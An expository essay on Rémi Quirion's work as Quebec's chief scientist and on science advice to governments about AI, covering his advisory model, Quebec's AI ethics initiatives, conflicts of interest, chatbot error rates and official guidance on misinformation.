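# Rémi Quirion on science advice to governments about AI

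## What a science adviser does, in Quirion's account

Rémi Quirion is a Canadian neuroscientist who was the first chief scientist of Quebec, from 2011 to 2026. The chief scientist gives ministers evidence and recommendations when research bears on a decision, and the ministers then decide. Since September 2021 Quirion has also been president of the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), which connects people who do this work worldwide. Governments now need such advice about artificial intelligence, and Quirion has said a little about how they might get it. He spoke briefly about AI at two hearings of the French parliament, in 2017 and 2019, and he developed his general views on advice while dealing with fish, floods, forestry and a pandemic.

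He earned his doctorate in pharmacology at the Université de Sherbrooke in 1980 and spent most of his career at McGill University in Montreal, where he studied depression, suicide, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. He has more than 750 publications, according to an official biography, the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Rémi Quirion* (2023). This work had not prepared him for politics, and when he took up the new post in 2011 there was "not even a job description", he recalled in a departure interview, University Affairs' *‘I shaped this role as I went along.’* He telephoned colleagues in England, Australia and New Zealand to ask what they did when a politician called. He learned to answer quickly, suggest ways forward and not get invested in the outcome.

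The holder of the office advises the minister responsible for the economy and innovation, and also heads the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's public research funder, which consisted of three separate funds until a recent merger. Quirion, Carty and colleagues (2016), in *Reflections on science advisory systems in Canada*, called this a "hybrid model" because it combines the role of the British chief adviser, who mostly advises, with that of the Israeli one, who heads funding councils. Heading the FRQ gives the adviser leverage and contacts, but also a stake in research funding. When finance officials wanted proof that research pays, Quirion's office worked with the consultancy KPMG on a study that found large economic returns from academic research. The finding may well be correct, but Quirion presented it while running the agency whose budget it supported. Similar caution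 is in order on AI, since the FRQ took the initiative in creating Obvia, Quebec's observatory on the technology's social effects.

INGSA grew out of a 2014 meeting in Auckland under Peter Gluckman, then chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister. Quirion helped found it and for some years was its only French speaker. That seems to have made him wary of recommending his own kind of post to other countries. In *Q&A* (Borthwick, 2021), an interview before INGSA's 2021 conference in Montreal, he described the single chief scientist as mostly a Commonwealth model and predicted that it "will not fly" in French-speaking Africa, where governments prefer committees and working groups.

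Quirion announced in the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ) report for 2024–2025 that he would hand over in spring 2026. The ecological economist Jérôme Dupras succeeded him on 15 June 2026, according to the office's page, Chief Scientist of Québec. Like Quirion, Dupras both advises the minister and heads the FRQ. He took office a few months before a provincial election, and a Canadian Press report on CJME in September 2026 described his plan to stay neutral and brief whichever government was elected.

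"Science advice and AI" can mean three different things. The first is advice about AI, which a minister wants before regulating the technology, buying it or funding research into it. The second is advice prepared with AI, and Quirion has remarked briefly in favour of using ChatGPT for this, with checks. The third is advice on any subject, such as vaccines or floods, given to a public that has been reading falsehoods made with AI. *Two Ways That Science Advice Underpins Science Diplomacy*, by Quirion, Allen and colleagues, refers to this wider setting when it mentions "information disorder" and accelerating technological change. An adviser may be good at one of these and poor at the others, for example using a chatbot sensibly to prepare a briefing but having no idea how a government should regulate the company that makes it.

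### Advising and deciding

Quirion described his model most fully on 7 December 2017 to OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices. AI was on the agenda that morning because Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy, was about to report on his work towards a French AI strategy. Quirion spoke only briefly about AI. He said that Montreal was booming, that companies were hiring students before they had finished their degrees, and that the technology would change law, public security and health care. Almost none of what he said about advice was specific to AI. He spoke in French, and quotations from French sources appear here in translation.

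Quirion told the members that his role was to supply evidence and make recommendations, and that "it is the politicians who decide in the end". According to the hearing record, OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017), he described science as only one part of what a decision-maker has to consider, and said that an adviser needs to understand the other parts. He also said that an adviser should explain why he proposes one solution over another, rather than just present the facts.

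Quirion thought that ministers listen to advisers they trust, and that phone calls and quick replies do more to build that trust than long reports. Academics are used to months of drafts and revisions, but a minister who calls may have to decide within hours. Quirion saw the academies, the learned societies that governments have consulted for centuries, as a complement to an adviser like him, because they have time to study a question in depth. This division of labour was still an aspiration in Canada. He called the Royal Society of Canada "rather dormant" and admitted to some envy of Britain, which had both a long-established chief adviser and a well-funded academy.

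At his second appearance before OPECST, on 28 November 2019, Quirion said that ministers had at first asked him for reports of a few pages but increasingly rang to ask what he could suggest by the next day (*Compte rendu n° 58*, 2019). One such request concerned pit bulls. Two neighbouring towns had opposite rules on the dogs, a bill was in preparation, and the public security minister wanted proposals quickly. Quirion could consult the boards of the three research funds, whose 45 members are experts in many fields. Villani inferred that one chief scientist can answer by the next morning, while a council needs time to convene.

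This is a real advantage, but it has a drawback that Quirion said little about. A telephone call leaves no public record, so unless the advice is published, outsiders can't tell whether a minister followed the evidence, overrode it for good reasons or ignored it. Quirion told the 2017 hearing that on controversial subjects the government "sometimes" made his opinions public, which implies that at other times it did not. Yet a year earlier, he and his colleagues had written warmly about a defunct Quebec advisory council that gave all its advice in public, took on long-range problems and kept an institutional memory. They also recalled that a 1980 Quebec white paper had set out to end the secrecy around advisory bodies on research.

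Advisers also disagree about what their role includes. Gluckman, who spoke just before Quirion in 2019, refuses to tell politicians what they should do. He distinguishes an advocate, who presses a position, from a "broker", who explains what is known and unknown, what the options are and what each would entail. Quirion does make recommendations. This is more useful to a minister in a hurry, but a recommendation nearly always contains a non-scientific judgement about what matters.

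Gluckman's own experience shows how hard it is to keep advice separate from decisions under pressure. After an earthquake damaged buildings in Wellington, ministers had to decide whether to evacuate the capital in case a larger one followed. By Gluckman's account, the prime minister announced that this was first of all a scientific decision, promised to do whatever the advisers recommended, and asked for their recommendation in writing. A politician can therefore hand the decision to advisers whatever their principles, and has a strong incentive to do so in an emergency.

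### Fish, caribou and pesticides

Quirion told the French parliamentarians about one case in which his evidence had prevailed and one in which it had not. Winter anglers in Quebec used live baitfish, often a highly invasive carp, and researchers had documented the risk that the fish would spread. His office proposed a ban to the ministry responsible for wildlife. The government adopted the ban, although it hurt sport-fishing tourism.

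A company wanted to log in the far north, but the roads it planned threatened caribou migration. Quirion's side suggested using an existing forest road instead. The government rejected the suggestion on economic grounds.

He concluded only that elected officials have to weigh other things and that having the evidence still helps them. The two cases support one part of his model, that an adviser can lose an argument and carry on. This matters in a job where, by his own count, he served 12 or 13 ministers in 14 years. *Celebrating Quebec's –and the globe's– chief scientist* (Dufour, 2025), a tribute by a long-time collaborator, gives the number as nine science ministers under four administrations. Legislation protects the post, whereas Ontario's similar position disappeared after a change of government. But the term was five years and the government that received the advice also decided on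 renewal, so the protection was limited.

Quirion chose these two cases himself, so they show little about whether advice changes decisions. Both proposals carried an economic cost. Anglers and tourist businesses bore it in one case, and a logging company would have borne it in the other. Quirion did not explain why the government accepted the first cost and refused the second. The sums may have been very different, or the company may have had better access to ministers. At the same hearing, he raised the possibility that having one scientist between researchers and politicians reduces lobbying, but the caribou case does not support this.

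On pesticides, the experts themselves disagree. The International Agency for Research on Cancer and the European food safety authority used different methods to assess the weedkiller glyphosate and reached conflicting conclusions. Senator Michel Amiel asked whether Quirion advised ministers to prefer one assessment over the other. Quirion replied that he relied on evidence, consulted bodies such as the Royal Society of Canada, and had heard from an environmental foundation that wanted various chemicals banned. He also considered the government's farming strategy. His opinions in such cases were therefore "generally nuanced", and he left the final choice to the politicians.

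That does not really answer the senator. A minister who faces two conflicting assessments needs to know why they conflict, for instance because the agencies asked different questions or used different data. Nuance might mean explaining this carefully, or it might mean declining to say. And if the government's farming strategy has already shaped the advice, the adviser has done some of the politician's weighing in advance, and the minister may not notice. Rolf Heuer, the physicist who chaired the European Commission's group of scientific advisers, described the difficulty in more detail at the 2019 hearing. He said that pesticide assessments contain both statistical uncertainty and uncertainty from the method, and that his group had found it hard to separate the two and explain them. His colleague Johannes Klumpers added that regulators assess one product at a time, while many citizens want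 to know what would happen if farmers stopped using pesticides altogether. More data on a single product will not answer that question.

### "What do we know about the virus?"

At a meeting with government officials early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the premier asked Quirion what they knew about the virus. Quirion answered, "Nothing." The premier objected that he could not say that at a press conference because people would panic. Quirion told University Affairs that this was a difficult moment and one of two that stood out from his tenure.

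The story shows why an adviser should be honest about what he doesn't know. An adviser who bluffs in the first week will have to retract in the third, and a politician who has repeated the bluff in public will not call him again. But the premier also had a point, because he had to tell the public what to do and "nothing" didn't help him do that. In Gluckman's description of brokering, the adviser starts by admitting what he doesn't know, then sets out the options and the consequences of each if the worst guesses turn out to be true. Quirion may have gone on to do this, but the anecdote ends with the premier's reply.

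The later interviews and hearings add only a little on uncertainty. In 2019 Quirion told the French office that no chief scientist knows everything. He found it easier to give advice on Alzheimer's disease, his own field, but suspected that his view was more biased there. He knew little about floods and depended on others. Even after repeated flooding, residents along the St Lawrence wanted compensation and wanted to rebuild on the same spot, but his office advised against rebuilding there. The politicians dealt with the emergency first, and later passed laws that barred rebuilding in the area or denied future compensation to owners who rebuilt anyway. Quirion concluded that some decisions can wait until the emergency is over and experts have had time to support them.

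In August 2021, Quirion spoke to Borthwick about institutions and said hardly anything about how to convey doubt. He argued that governments cannot build a system of advice in the middle of an emergency, and that politicians and advisers should know each other beforehand so that "you don't have to start dating during an emergency". This helps explain his exchange with the premier, since it is easier to say "nothing" to someone who already trusts you. He admired Britain's system, but mentioned that a group of scientists there set up a parallel one during the pandemic because they thought the official advisers were too close to the government. The main asset of Quirion's model is closeness to ministers, which the British critics treated as a reason for distrust. He did not say how an adviser keeps the confidence of both ministers and such critics.

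In the University Affairs interview, Quirion advised his successor to listen well, stay humble, win a few small victories early and not pretend to have all the answers. He also warned against imposing a personal agenda and against forgetting civil society.

The following comparison with AI is analysis, not something Quirion has said. In early 2020 scientists everywhere knew little about the virus, and they could all read new results as laboratories published them. When a minister asks what a new AI system can do, part of the answer may already exist inside the company that built it, so "Nothing" would be the wrong reply even from an adviser who personally knew nothing. The adviser would do better to separate what outsiders have tested from what the company has reported about itself, and to tell the minister what to ask the company for. A list of 45 experts is also less useful for AI than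 for floods if many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies. Olga Givernet, a French deputy, raised this worry in 2019, pointing to an AI research centre in Paris with 80 researchers and 20 doctoral students, all under Facebook's control.

AI systems also change while people study them. Viruses do too, and the difference is one of degree, but developers change their systems deliberately and often, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Quebec could postpone its decision on rebuilding because the river would still be there, but a government that postpones a decision on AI may end up with excellent evidence about products that people no longer use. This would most affect academies, whose reports take longer. Slow work still suits questions that stay much the same from one model to the next, such as who should pay when an automated decision harms someone.

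Givernet's proposed remedy was an international body for AI similar to the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. Quirion thought such a body could be of interest but would need more power than the IPCC, whose reports he called excellent but whose impact he found hard to see. Heuer replied that it needed credibility more than power, and that this would take money, time and independence from politicians. Quirion did not say which powers he had in mind. A body that could bind governments would cross the line he had drawn in 2017 between advising and deciding, but one that could only require companies to show their evidence would still be an adviser, and could draw on that evidence in its advice.

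## Ethics and public consultation as part of advice on AI

Most of Quirion's recorded remarks on AI concern its effects on society. Between 2017 and 2019 he argued that a government needs research on those effects and a public discussion of values, as well as advice from people who understand the technology. Researchers can measure how many people lose their jobs to automation, but deciding which of those losses are unfair requires ethical argument. Public consultation can show what citizens will accept, though they sometimes accept what is unfair to a minority or reject what would have harmed nobody.

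Quirion hosted a breakfast on AI for members of Quebec's National Assembly on 27 March 2019. In the programme, the Scientifique en chef du Québec's *Le Québec face à l'intelligence artificielle* (2019), he wrote that AI aroused "as much hope as fear", and asked both what it would do to society and how Quebecers saw the changes ahead. One of the speakers, Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin of the research centre CIRANO, presented two different estimates of the effect on jobs. The OECD had calculated in 2016 that automation could entirely replace 9.2% of Canadian jobs. The Brookfield Institute in Toronto had concluded in 2018 that automation seriously threatened 42% of Canadian workers over the next 10 or 20 years. The two estimates measured different things, and a legislator who heard only one would have left with a poor idea of the problem.

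She also presented a survey of what Quebecers themselves expected. The legislators still needed an argument about fairness to decide whether someone who loses a job to software has a stronger claim on the state than someone who loses it to a foreign competitor, because they could not settle that from the estimates or the survey.

### The Liège speech

Quirion had set out his own hopes and fears a year earlier, on 31 May 2018, at a congress on the public and cooperative economy in Liège, Belgium. Much of his slide presentation, *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018), promoted Quebec's AI sector. He described AI as an area of "world leadership" for Quebec, introduced Montreal's best-known researchers and put recent developments in the city at more than two billion Canadian dollars. He expected AI to improve health care, transport, the environment and culture. As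 a research funder, he first raised the difficulties of recruiting and keeping good people and of stopping companies from emptying the universities.

He then turned to AI's "more worrying side" and listed employment, security, democracy, ethics, and people's working, social and private lives. In later slides he added bias by sex, ethnic origin and age, and a possible divide between the countries and groups that benefit from AI and those that don't. He also asked what values developers build into transport algorithms. Ethics is an odd item to include in this list because it applies to all the others: it is how people judge whether a given loss, such as of jobs or security, is acceptable.

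His main example was Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' personal data for political campaigning. Quirion put the number of users affected at 75 million and concluded that AI needed vigilance and ethical limits. The case is a better argument for privacy law than for worry about AI in particular, because the scandal was mainly that a company got data it should not have had. But it also shows why a minister needs more than technical advice. An engineer can explain how the data leaked, and a political scientist can try to estimate whether the advertising changed any votes, but neither can settle the ethical question of whether campaigns should be free to target voters by personality, even with data they obtained legally.

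Quirion also co-wrote two newspaper articles on AI that spring. One, with Cédric Villani, appeared in *Le Devoir* on 14 March 2018 and dealt with AI's social effects. The other, with Alan Bernstein, appeared in *La Presse* on 28 April. Quirion explained in the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Chief scientist of Québec's Report 2017-2018* (2018) that he wrote them to make Quebec's position on AI better understood. Bernstein headed CIFAR, the research institute in charge of Canada's AI strategy, and Villani worked on France's. Both had a professional interest in seeing AI develop, and in seeing it develop responsibly.

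### The Montreal Declaration

The public discussion of values began with a forum in Montreal on 2 and 3 November 2017. The Université de Montréal organised it with the FRQ and the city's convention centre, and about 400 people came. The organisers launched a draft declaration on responsible AI there, built around seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. By the time of the Liège speech, they had held more than 20 meetings to discuss the draft in places such as cafés, museums and classrooms.

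The final text, which Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable published in its 2018 report, *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal*, has ten principles. Knowledge is no longer a separate principle, equity has replaced justice, and solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development are new. The discussions may well have caused these changes, but experts, officials and companies took part alongside citizens, so comparing the two lists can't show whose views prevailed.

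The drafters deliberated in public because they thought it would settle controversies collectively, improve the thinking and make the proposals more legitimate. In the preamble they wrote that citizens should determine the moral and political ends that justify taking risks. This fits Quirion's view that experts advise and elected officials decide, because it gives the experts no special authority over ends. The meetings may not have shown what Quebecers in general would accept, because people who go to a museum to discuss the ethics of algorithms are probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours, and may be more worried or more enthusiastic about it.

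As advice to a minister, the Declaration is uneven. Its principles are not ranked, and the weight of each can vary with circumstances, so a minister who has to choose between privacy and public security will find both values in the text but no guidance on which should prevail. Other provisions are quite specific. Under these, public authorities should have access to the code of algorithms, including private ones, to check them, and developers should test systems before putting them on the market and open those tests to the authorities. These rules would be very useful to an adviser who wanted to know what a company's system could do, but the Declaration has no legal force, so a company can ignore them.

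### An observatory and a world organisation

In Liège, Quirion proposed two institutions to continue this work. The first was the observatory now called Obvia, on which the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ) held a workshop on 27 March 2018. (Quirion's slide gives 2017, but the FRQ's press release and annual report both give 2018.) Nearly 100 people came from all of Quebec's universities as well as ministries, civil society and the AI sector. In the press release, *Le Québec jette les bases d'un observatoire mondial sur les impacts sociétaux* (2018), Quirion said the discussions confirmed the need for an observatory that would involve the various interests in society.

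The FRQ called for proposals for the observatory on 4 May, and Quirion invited the press to the launch on 3 December 2018, a day before the final Declaration came out. The observatory is based at Université Laval in Quebec City. Its mandate covers research, monitoring, training, support for public decisions and a continuing dialogue with citizens. It was supposed to supply both the measurements and some of the public discussion, but it could not make companies hand over evidence, and companies that tested AI in public services did not have to share the data they collected.

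The second institution was a world AI organisation, which Quebec's premier had announced on a visit to Paris in March 2018. The provincial budget that month gave five million dollars to Montréal International, the city's investment promotion agency, to help set it up. Member states were to use the organisation to agree on standards for AI, and it would also bring together companies, scientists and civil society. It was also meant to bring prestige to Montreal and, according to the budget, "added value" to the city's AI sector.

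No such organisation resulted. The governments of Canada and Quebec later announced an international centre of expertise on AI in Montreal, which Quebec presented as the outcome of its effort to bring an international AI body to the city. The centre works within the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of several governments. It can supply expertise, a much smaller role than that of a body where member states settle standards. The idea of a large international institution led by Quebec survived, though. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024), a working group on AI governance suggested in 2023 that the province lead the creation of a "CERN" for AI, a reference to the European physics laboratory.

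### The innovation council's consultation

That working group was part of a consultation on how Quebec should govern AI. The government assigned the consultation to its innovation council on 27 April 2023, and in *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023) the economy minister's office named Quirion first among the people who would lead the discussions. The council divided the subject into six themes. Quirion co-led the one on public and private investment with Julien Billot of Scale AI, a consortium that supports AI projects in industry, and Luc Vinet of IVADO, a university-based AI research institute. The heads of three bodies that distributed or received public money for AI research therefore led the discussion of how the state should spend such money.

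Quirion opened the workshop on research funding at the FRQ's Montreal office on 27 June 2023. He recalled that Quebec researchers had been pioneers, citing the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and the observatory. According to the notes in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, participants complained that there was no precise definition of "responsible" AI and no criteria for applying the word. The Declaration's broad principles may have made agreement easier in 2018, but more than four years later, specialists advising on public spending still did not know what the term required of them.

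One participant claimed that the social sciences and humanities received only 1% of the state's investment in AI, and another thought the $5,600 a year that some key observatory researchers received was too little. Of the 18 people consulted on research investment, three worked for the FRQ and one for IVADO. Even so, the group thought longer grants mattered more than larger budgets, and it wanted criteria for public investment and ways to measure the results.

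Experts dominated the wider consultation too. Nearly 250 took part, according to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024). The public could answer an online questionnaire for 36 days, which produced 422 complete responses, and nearly 1,500 people registered for a forum on 2 November 2023. This is a respectable way to collect arguments that the experts may have missed, but the respondents selected themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of what the population would accept. The council's work also delayed a consultation of citizens about AI in public administration, as the Gouvernement du Québec explained in its AI measures for 2024–2026.

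The council published its report on 5 February 2024, with 12 main recommendations and 25 supporting ones. The report called for a law on AI, as the law firm BLG explained to clients in *Ready for AI* (2024). This matters for judging the approach because critics had argued that Quebec was using talk of ethics to avoid making law.

### Promoting AI and advising on it

IRIS, a progressive research institute in Montreal, published the best-known version of that criticism the day before Quirion's 2019 breakfast. In *Financer l'intelligence artificielle, quelles retombées économiques et sociales pour le Québec ?*, Lomazzi, Lavoie-Moore and Gélinas (2019) calculated that Quebec and Ottawa had committed more than two billion dollars to AI and related infrastructure without any guarantee that the public would benefit. They complained that a government advisory council had relied on the most optimistic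 forecasts, such as one of 15 trillion dollars of growth by 2030, when another firm's figure was 400 times smaller. That comparison is unfair, because the first figure was for growth in the world economy and the second was for the AI sector's revenue in 2025.

They had stronger grounds for concern about who would profit. Large technology companies were buying promising start-ups along with their patents, so research that Quebec had subsidised could enrich shareholders elsewhere. This is more or less what happened to Element AI, a Montreal company that symbolised the province's ambitions. In 2019 the Quebec government and the manager of the province's pension funds put about 132 million dollars into it. The American company ServiceNow bought it the following year for 230 million, although investors had recently valued it at over 600 million.

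Lomazzi and colleagues also asked whether the discussion of ethics was a *show de boucane*, a smokescreen. They argued that a public consultation can serve to make people accept a risk as well as to hear them, and that an observatory only studies harm after it has happened. Meanwhile, companies continue to operate without binding rules. They noted that the FRQ was funding the observatory with 7.5 million dollars over five years, and that a former minister had said its purpose was to "reassure the population". An observatory with that purpose would be useless as a source of advice, because it would have to play down any harm it found.

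Research and consultation can lay the groundwork for law. Legislators need evidence of harm to know what to prohibit, and the 2023 consultation did lead to a recommendation to legislate. But that recommendation came six years after the Montreal forum. Ethical discussion does not have to take the place of law, as the critics may have thought, but they were right that it can go on for a long time without producing any.

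In *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, Colleret and Gingras (2020) criticized the advisers. They mapped 88 people who sat on AI advisory committees or ran the main institutes, and found that the same few did both. The committee that drew up Quebec's AI strategy recommended 80 million dollars for Mila, Montreal's deep-learning institute. One of its co-chairs also chaired Mila's board, and the other was rector of the Université de Montréal, which had helped found Mila. Colleret and Gingras did not allege that anyone had broken the law, but they accused the government of naively accepting promises that Quebec could become a world leader. They expected AI to be useful but to fall far short of the most optimistic predictions. AI has since advanced much further than they expected, but their objection to letting the beneficiaries of a policy design it does not depend on that forecast and remains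 a good one.

Neither study names Quirion. Lomazzi and colleagues mention the FRQ only as the observatory's funder. Colleret and Gingras mention it as the funder of three research chairs at IVADO and compare its budget with AI funding. By their count, Quebec gave the main AI institutes just over 80 million dollars in 2019, about 20 million more than the whole budget of the FRQ's branch for natural sciences and engineering. So the FRQ was a minor source of AI money. It also supports Colleret and Gingras's own research centre. Still, their criticism applies indirectly to Quirion, because in Liège he too had promised "world leadership", and he had joined the premier's missions abroad to promote Quebec research.

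His office therefore promoted AI, paid for the study of its harms and advised the government about it. The risk that everyone involved would know what Quirion hoped to hear is greater than the risk that he would suppress a finding. Researchers at the observatory depend on an agency whose head has said publicly that Quebec leads in AI, so they may choose gentler questions without being asked. The observatory has also worked closely with the industry. In June 2024 it held a day on the responsible adoption of AI at a research laboratory of the video-game company Ubisoft, with the FRQ and the innovation council as partners, according to Obvia's *Action IA*. Such contacts can give researchers access to systems they would not otherwise see, but also make it more awkward to publish something damaging about a partner.

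The arrangement has a good defence. Somebody has to pay for research on harm, and a public agency that funds every discipline has more reason to do so than companies and AI institutes. The FRQ took the initiative when enthusiasm for AI was high, and it gave the work to university researchers after an open call. Quirion's suggestion that a single adviser reduces lobbying is also more plausible here than in the caribou case. The head of one institute will naturally recommend that institute, but a chief scientist also answers to philosophers and biologists, who would notice if computer scientists got all the funding.

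But Quebec never really tried this on AI. It relied on a special committee for its main investment strategy, and Quirion is not on Colleret and Gingras's list of its members. In 2023 he helped lead the discussion of investment, but alongside the heads of two organisations that had an interest in the outcome. A single adviser can check lobbying only if the government sends him the lobbyists' proposals and he has no stake in the result.

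The government could have separated the two roles when it reorganised the agency. Its minister tabled the bill for a single FRQ in February 2024 (Fonds de recherche du Québec, 2025), but the double role survived the merger. A smaller change would be to guarantee the observatory's budget for long periods, so that its researchers had less to fear from an unwelcome result, and to publish the FRQ's interests alongside the chief scientist's advice on AI. Participants in the investment group's workshop for the private sector went further and proposed that a neutral outside body assess the effects of AI systems. The people who promote the sector would then no longer judge particular products, and the chief scientist would be free to explain the findings to ministers.

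## Generative AI, misinformation and trust in advice

"In AI, things move very fast!" Quirion wrote in his 2017–2018 annual report, published by the Fonds de recherche du Québec. He had just listed the articles he had co-written and the missions and round tables he had joined, so he may have meant his busy year as much as the technology. In autumn 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out, he spoke at a forum in Kyoto about the good and bad sides of AI in education and research. He also discussed access to government data in the age of AI with Quebec's deputy ministers, according to the Chief Scientist of Québec's 2023–2024 report.

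In a departure interview, University Affairs asked Quirion what the chief scientist's role should look like in 10 or 15 years. He said it should include tools like ChatGPT, which were "already useful" for getting initial information on unfamiliar subjects, as long as the adviser ran quality checks and verified the output. He added that officials' trust still depended on human connection, which AI could not replace.

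This is a cautious forecast for someone who thinks AI moves fast. Asked about the late 2030s, he described something an adviser could already do. Companies replace their models within months or even days. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. An adviser who worked out last spring which chatbot to rely on, and for what, has to work it out again. Quirion's rule applies to any product, but how much checking an adviser needs to do varies a great deal with the one they use.

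### Checking an unfamiliar subject

The problem with his advice is that people are worst at spotting errors in subjects they don't know. Quirion would probably notice a false claim about Alzheimer's disease, but he has little need for a chatbot to introduce him to that subject. In a briefing on floods, he would have trouble telling a false claim from the true ones around it.

Suppose an adviser asks a chatbot 100 factual questions and it cannot answer 40 of them correctly. The number of wrong answers the adviser receives then depends on how often the chatbot guesses instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of such questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that rate, the adviser would get 60 right answers, about 24 wrong ones and 16 refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon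 guessed on only 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which would mean about 2 wrong answers and 38 refusals. Excluding refusals, more than a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers would be wrong, compared with about 3% of Gemini 4 Argon's.

The example makes Argon look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that both models can answer the same 60 questions. Argon answered only about 48% correctly, so on 100 questions like those in the test it would still give about 2 wrong answers but would refuse 50 times. A refusal is inconvenient for an adviser with a minister waiting, but unlike a wrong answer, it shows him which questions to take to somebody else. This is a good reason to prefer a model that refuses when it doesn't have the answer, and much the same reason "Nothing" was a better answer to the premier than a guess about the virus.

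These rates are not fixed. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had put Argon's rate at 15%, which would give 6 wrong answers in the example instead of 2. The firm updated its test in between, which probably explains the drop, although the rate for another model, GPT-6 Astra, hardly changed. The questions are also hard. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the 6,000 questions cover six fields, come from academic and industry sources, and test what a model can recall. An adviser's everyday questions are often easier, and a chatbot that searches the web will probably make fewer mistakes.

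When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, it blamed models' guessing on the way developers and testers usually grade them. Most tests give marks for correct answers and take none off for wrong ones, so a model scores better by attempting every question, like a student in a multiple-choice exam. At that time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and guessed on 11% of the rest, or about 5 wrong answers in 100 questions. The tools are becoming much better suited to the use Quirion proposed, but an adviser has to choose among them, and the models that get the most answers right do not always guess the least.

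His own practice suggests having a specialist check the chatbot's answer for remaining errors, since he already relied on specialists for subjects such as floods. Even if the adviser is going to call a specialist anyway, the chatbot can first help him work out that he needs a hydrologist rather than a civil engineer, and help him prepare better questions. The specialist can also correct the chatbot's answer in less time than it would take to write one.

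The check works less well for omissions. A specialist can mark the false statements in a chatbot's answer and still not notice that the most important point is missing. So the adviser should first ask the specialist what a minister needs to know, and then show what the chatbot produced. He should also ask where the specialist's answer comes from, because a busy expert may have consulted the same chatbot.

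Quirion's office has since published stricter advice for officials. In *Naviguer dans les désordres de l'information*, a guide for holders of public office in Quebec, Dirwimmer and Michaud (2025) tell them not to enter confidential or sensitive information into AI tools. This affects science advice because a minister's question can itself be confidential. An adviser who asks a public chatbot about the effects of banning a pesticide may reveal to the company running the chatbot that the government is considering a ban. Dirwimmer and Michaud recommend tools trained on limited, internal data, and tools that let users trace how they reached a result. They also want managers to keep their teams from becoming dependent on AI for analysis and decisions.

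Officials should also tell colleagues or the public when they have used generative AI, in a short note or with a watermark. For example, an adviser who uses ChatGPT to start drafting a briefing should tell the minister. This may slightly reduce the minister's trust in the briefing, but the minister will trust the adviser much less after learning about the chatbot only once a mistake has been made.

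Quirion is probably right that ministers won't form the same relationship with a chatbot, but chatbots do compete with part of his job. He recalled in the same interview that in 2011 the minister wanted somebody to answer questions, to avoid having to contact several universities. A minister can now get an answer in a minute without contacting anybody. The adviser can still judge whether that answer is good, and the minister can call the adviser back if it turns out to be wrong. This makes trust more important, as Quirion said, but personal contact doesn't replace checking, because a minister can trust a likeable adviser who checks nothing.

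### Three kinds of false or harmful information

An adviser who repeats a chatbot's error in good faith is spreading misinformation, which Dirwimmer and Michaud define as false information that people share without meaning to do harm. They adapted their definitions from the researcher Claire Wardle. Disinformation is false information that people share deliberately to harm or manipulate. Malinformation is genuine information that people take out of context, share only in part or make public when it is private, also to manipulate or harm.

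The same false sentence can therefore be disinformation when its inventor posts it and misinformation when a worried grandmother passes it on. The difference affects how an official should respond. Accusing the grandmother of lying would be unjust and would probably harden her view, and the guide warns officials against presuming bad intent. Malinformation raises a different problem because a fact-checker who examines a leaked message will find that it is real. The official then has to supply the missing context, which takes longer to read than the message.

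Dirwimmer and Michaud attribute the present disorder to generative AI and to changes in the media and world politics. Generative AI lets people make misleading content that looks real and is tailored to its audience, and coordinate its publication across several platforms and countries. States can use it to start divisive conversations during elections. In their guide, Dirwimmer and Michaud also worry about governments' own use of AI, because companies have rarely designed the tools around public-service principles such as transparency and reproducibility.

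But much of the damage the guide describes did not need generative AI. It cites an estimate by the Council of Canadian Academies that vaccine hesitancy, fed by false or misleading information, led to 2,800 additional deaths and 13,000 hospitalisations. Such claims about vaccines were circulating well before ChatGPT existed. The guide places these deaths in the first wave of the pandemic, which can't be right, because no vaccine was available then. The slip is small, but it got past an editorial committee of academics and officials, which shows how an error can survive among careful people when none of them checks that particular fact.

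The advice on fake images shows how quickly guidance on AI can become outdated. Dirwimmer and Michaud warned in October 2025 that AI images were becoming hard or impossible to detect with the naked eye. They still suggested looking for the wrong number of fingers, blurred crowds and very smooth skin, but added that developers would probably fix these flaws in the long term. An official who relies on counting fingers may now be worse off than one with no method, because a normal hand will reassure him. Their other suggestions, to look at the context and search for earlier uses of the image, should stay useful for longer. Searching will expose an old flood photograph passed off as new, but it may find nothing for a newly generated picture.

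### Correcting falsehoods and preparing people for them

In his foreword to the guide, Quirion wrote that it was becoming harder for anyone to tell true from false. He mentioned heated municipal councils and foreign influence operations during elections, but referred to AI only when listing research that the FRQ supports, which includes work on the responsible use of AI. His remedies were mostly about communication. The FRQ supports the *Détecteur de rumeurs* (rumour detector), in which the news agency Agence Science-Presse checks popular claims, and gives grants to researchers who explain their work to the public. Quirion wrote that the guide was only a starting point and that meetings with specialists would follow.

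The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ) had also made the subject the theme of its annual forum two years running. The 2023 forum was about democracy in a time of disinformation. The forum on 28 November 2024 was about whether trust in science is a matter of communication, and nearly 300 people took part, according to the FRQ. The speakers discussed how scientists can stay credible when everyone is competing for their audience's attention. People who attend a forum on trust in science, even online, mostly trust science already, so the attendance figure is evidence of interest among them but not among the wider public.

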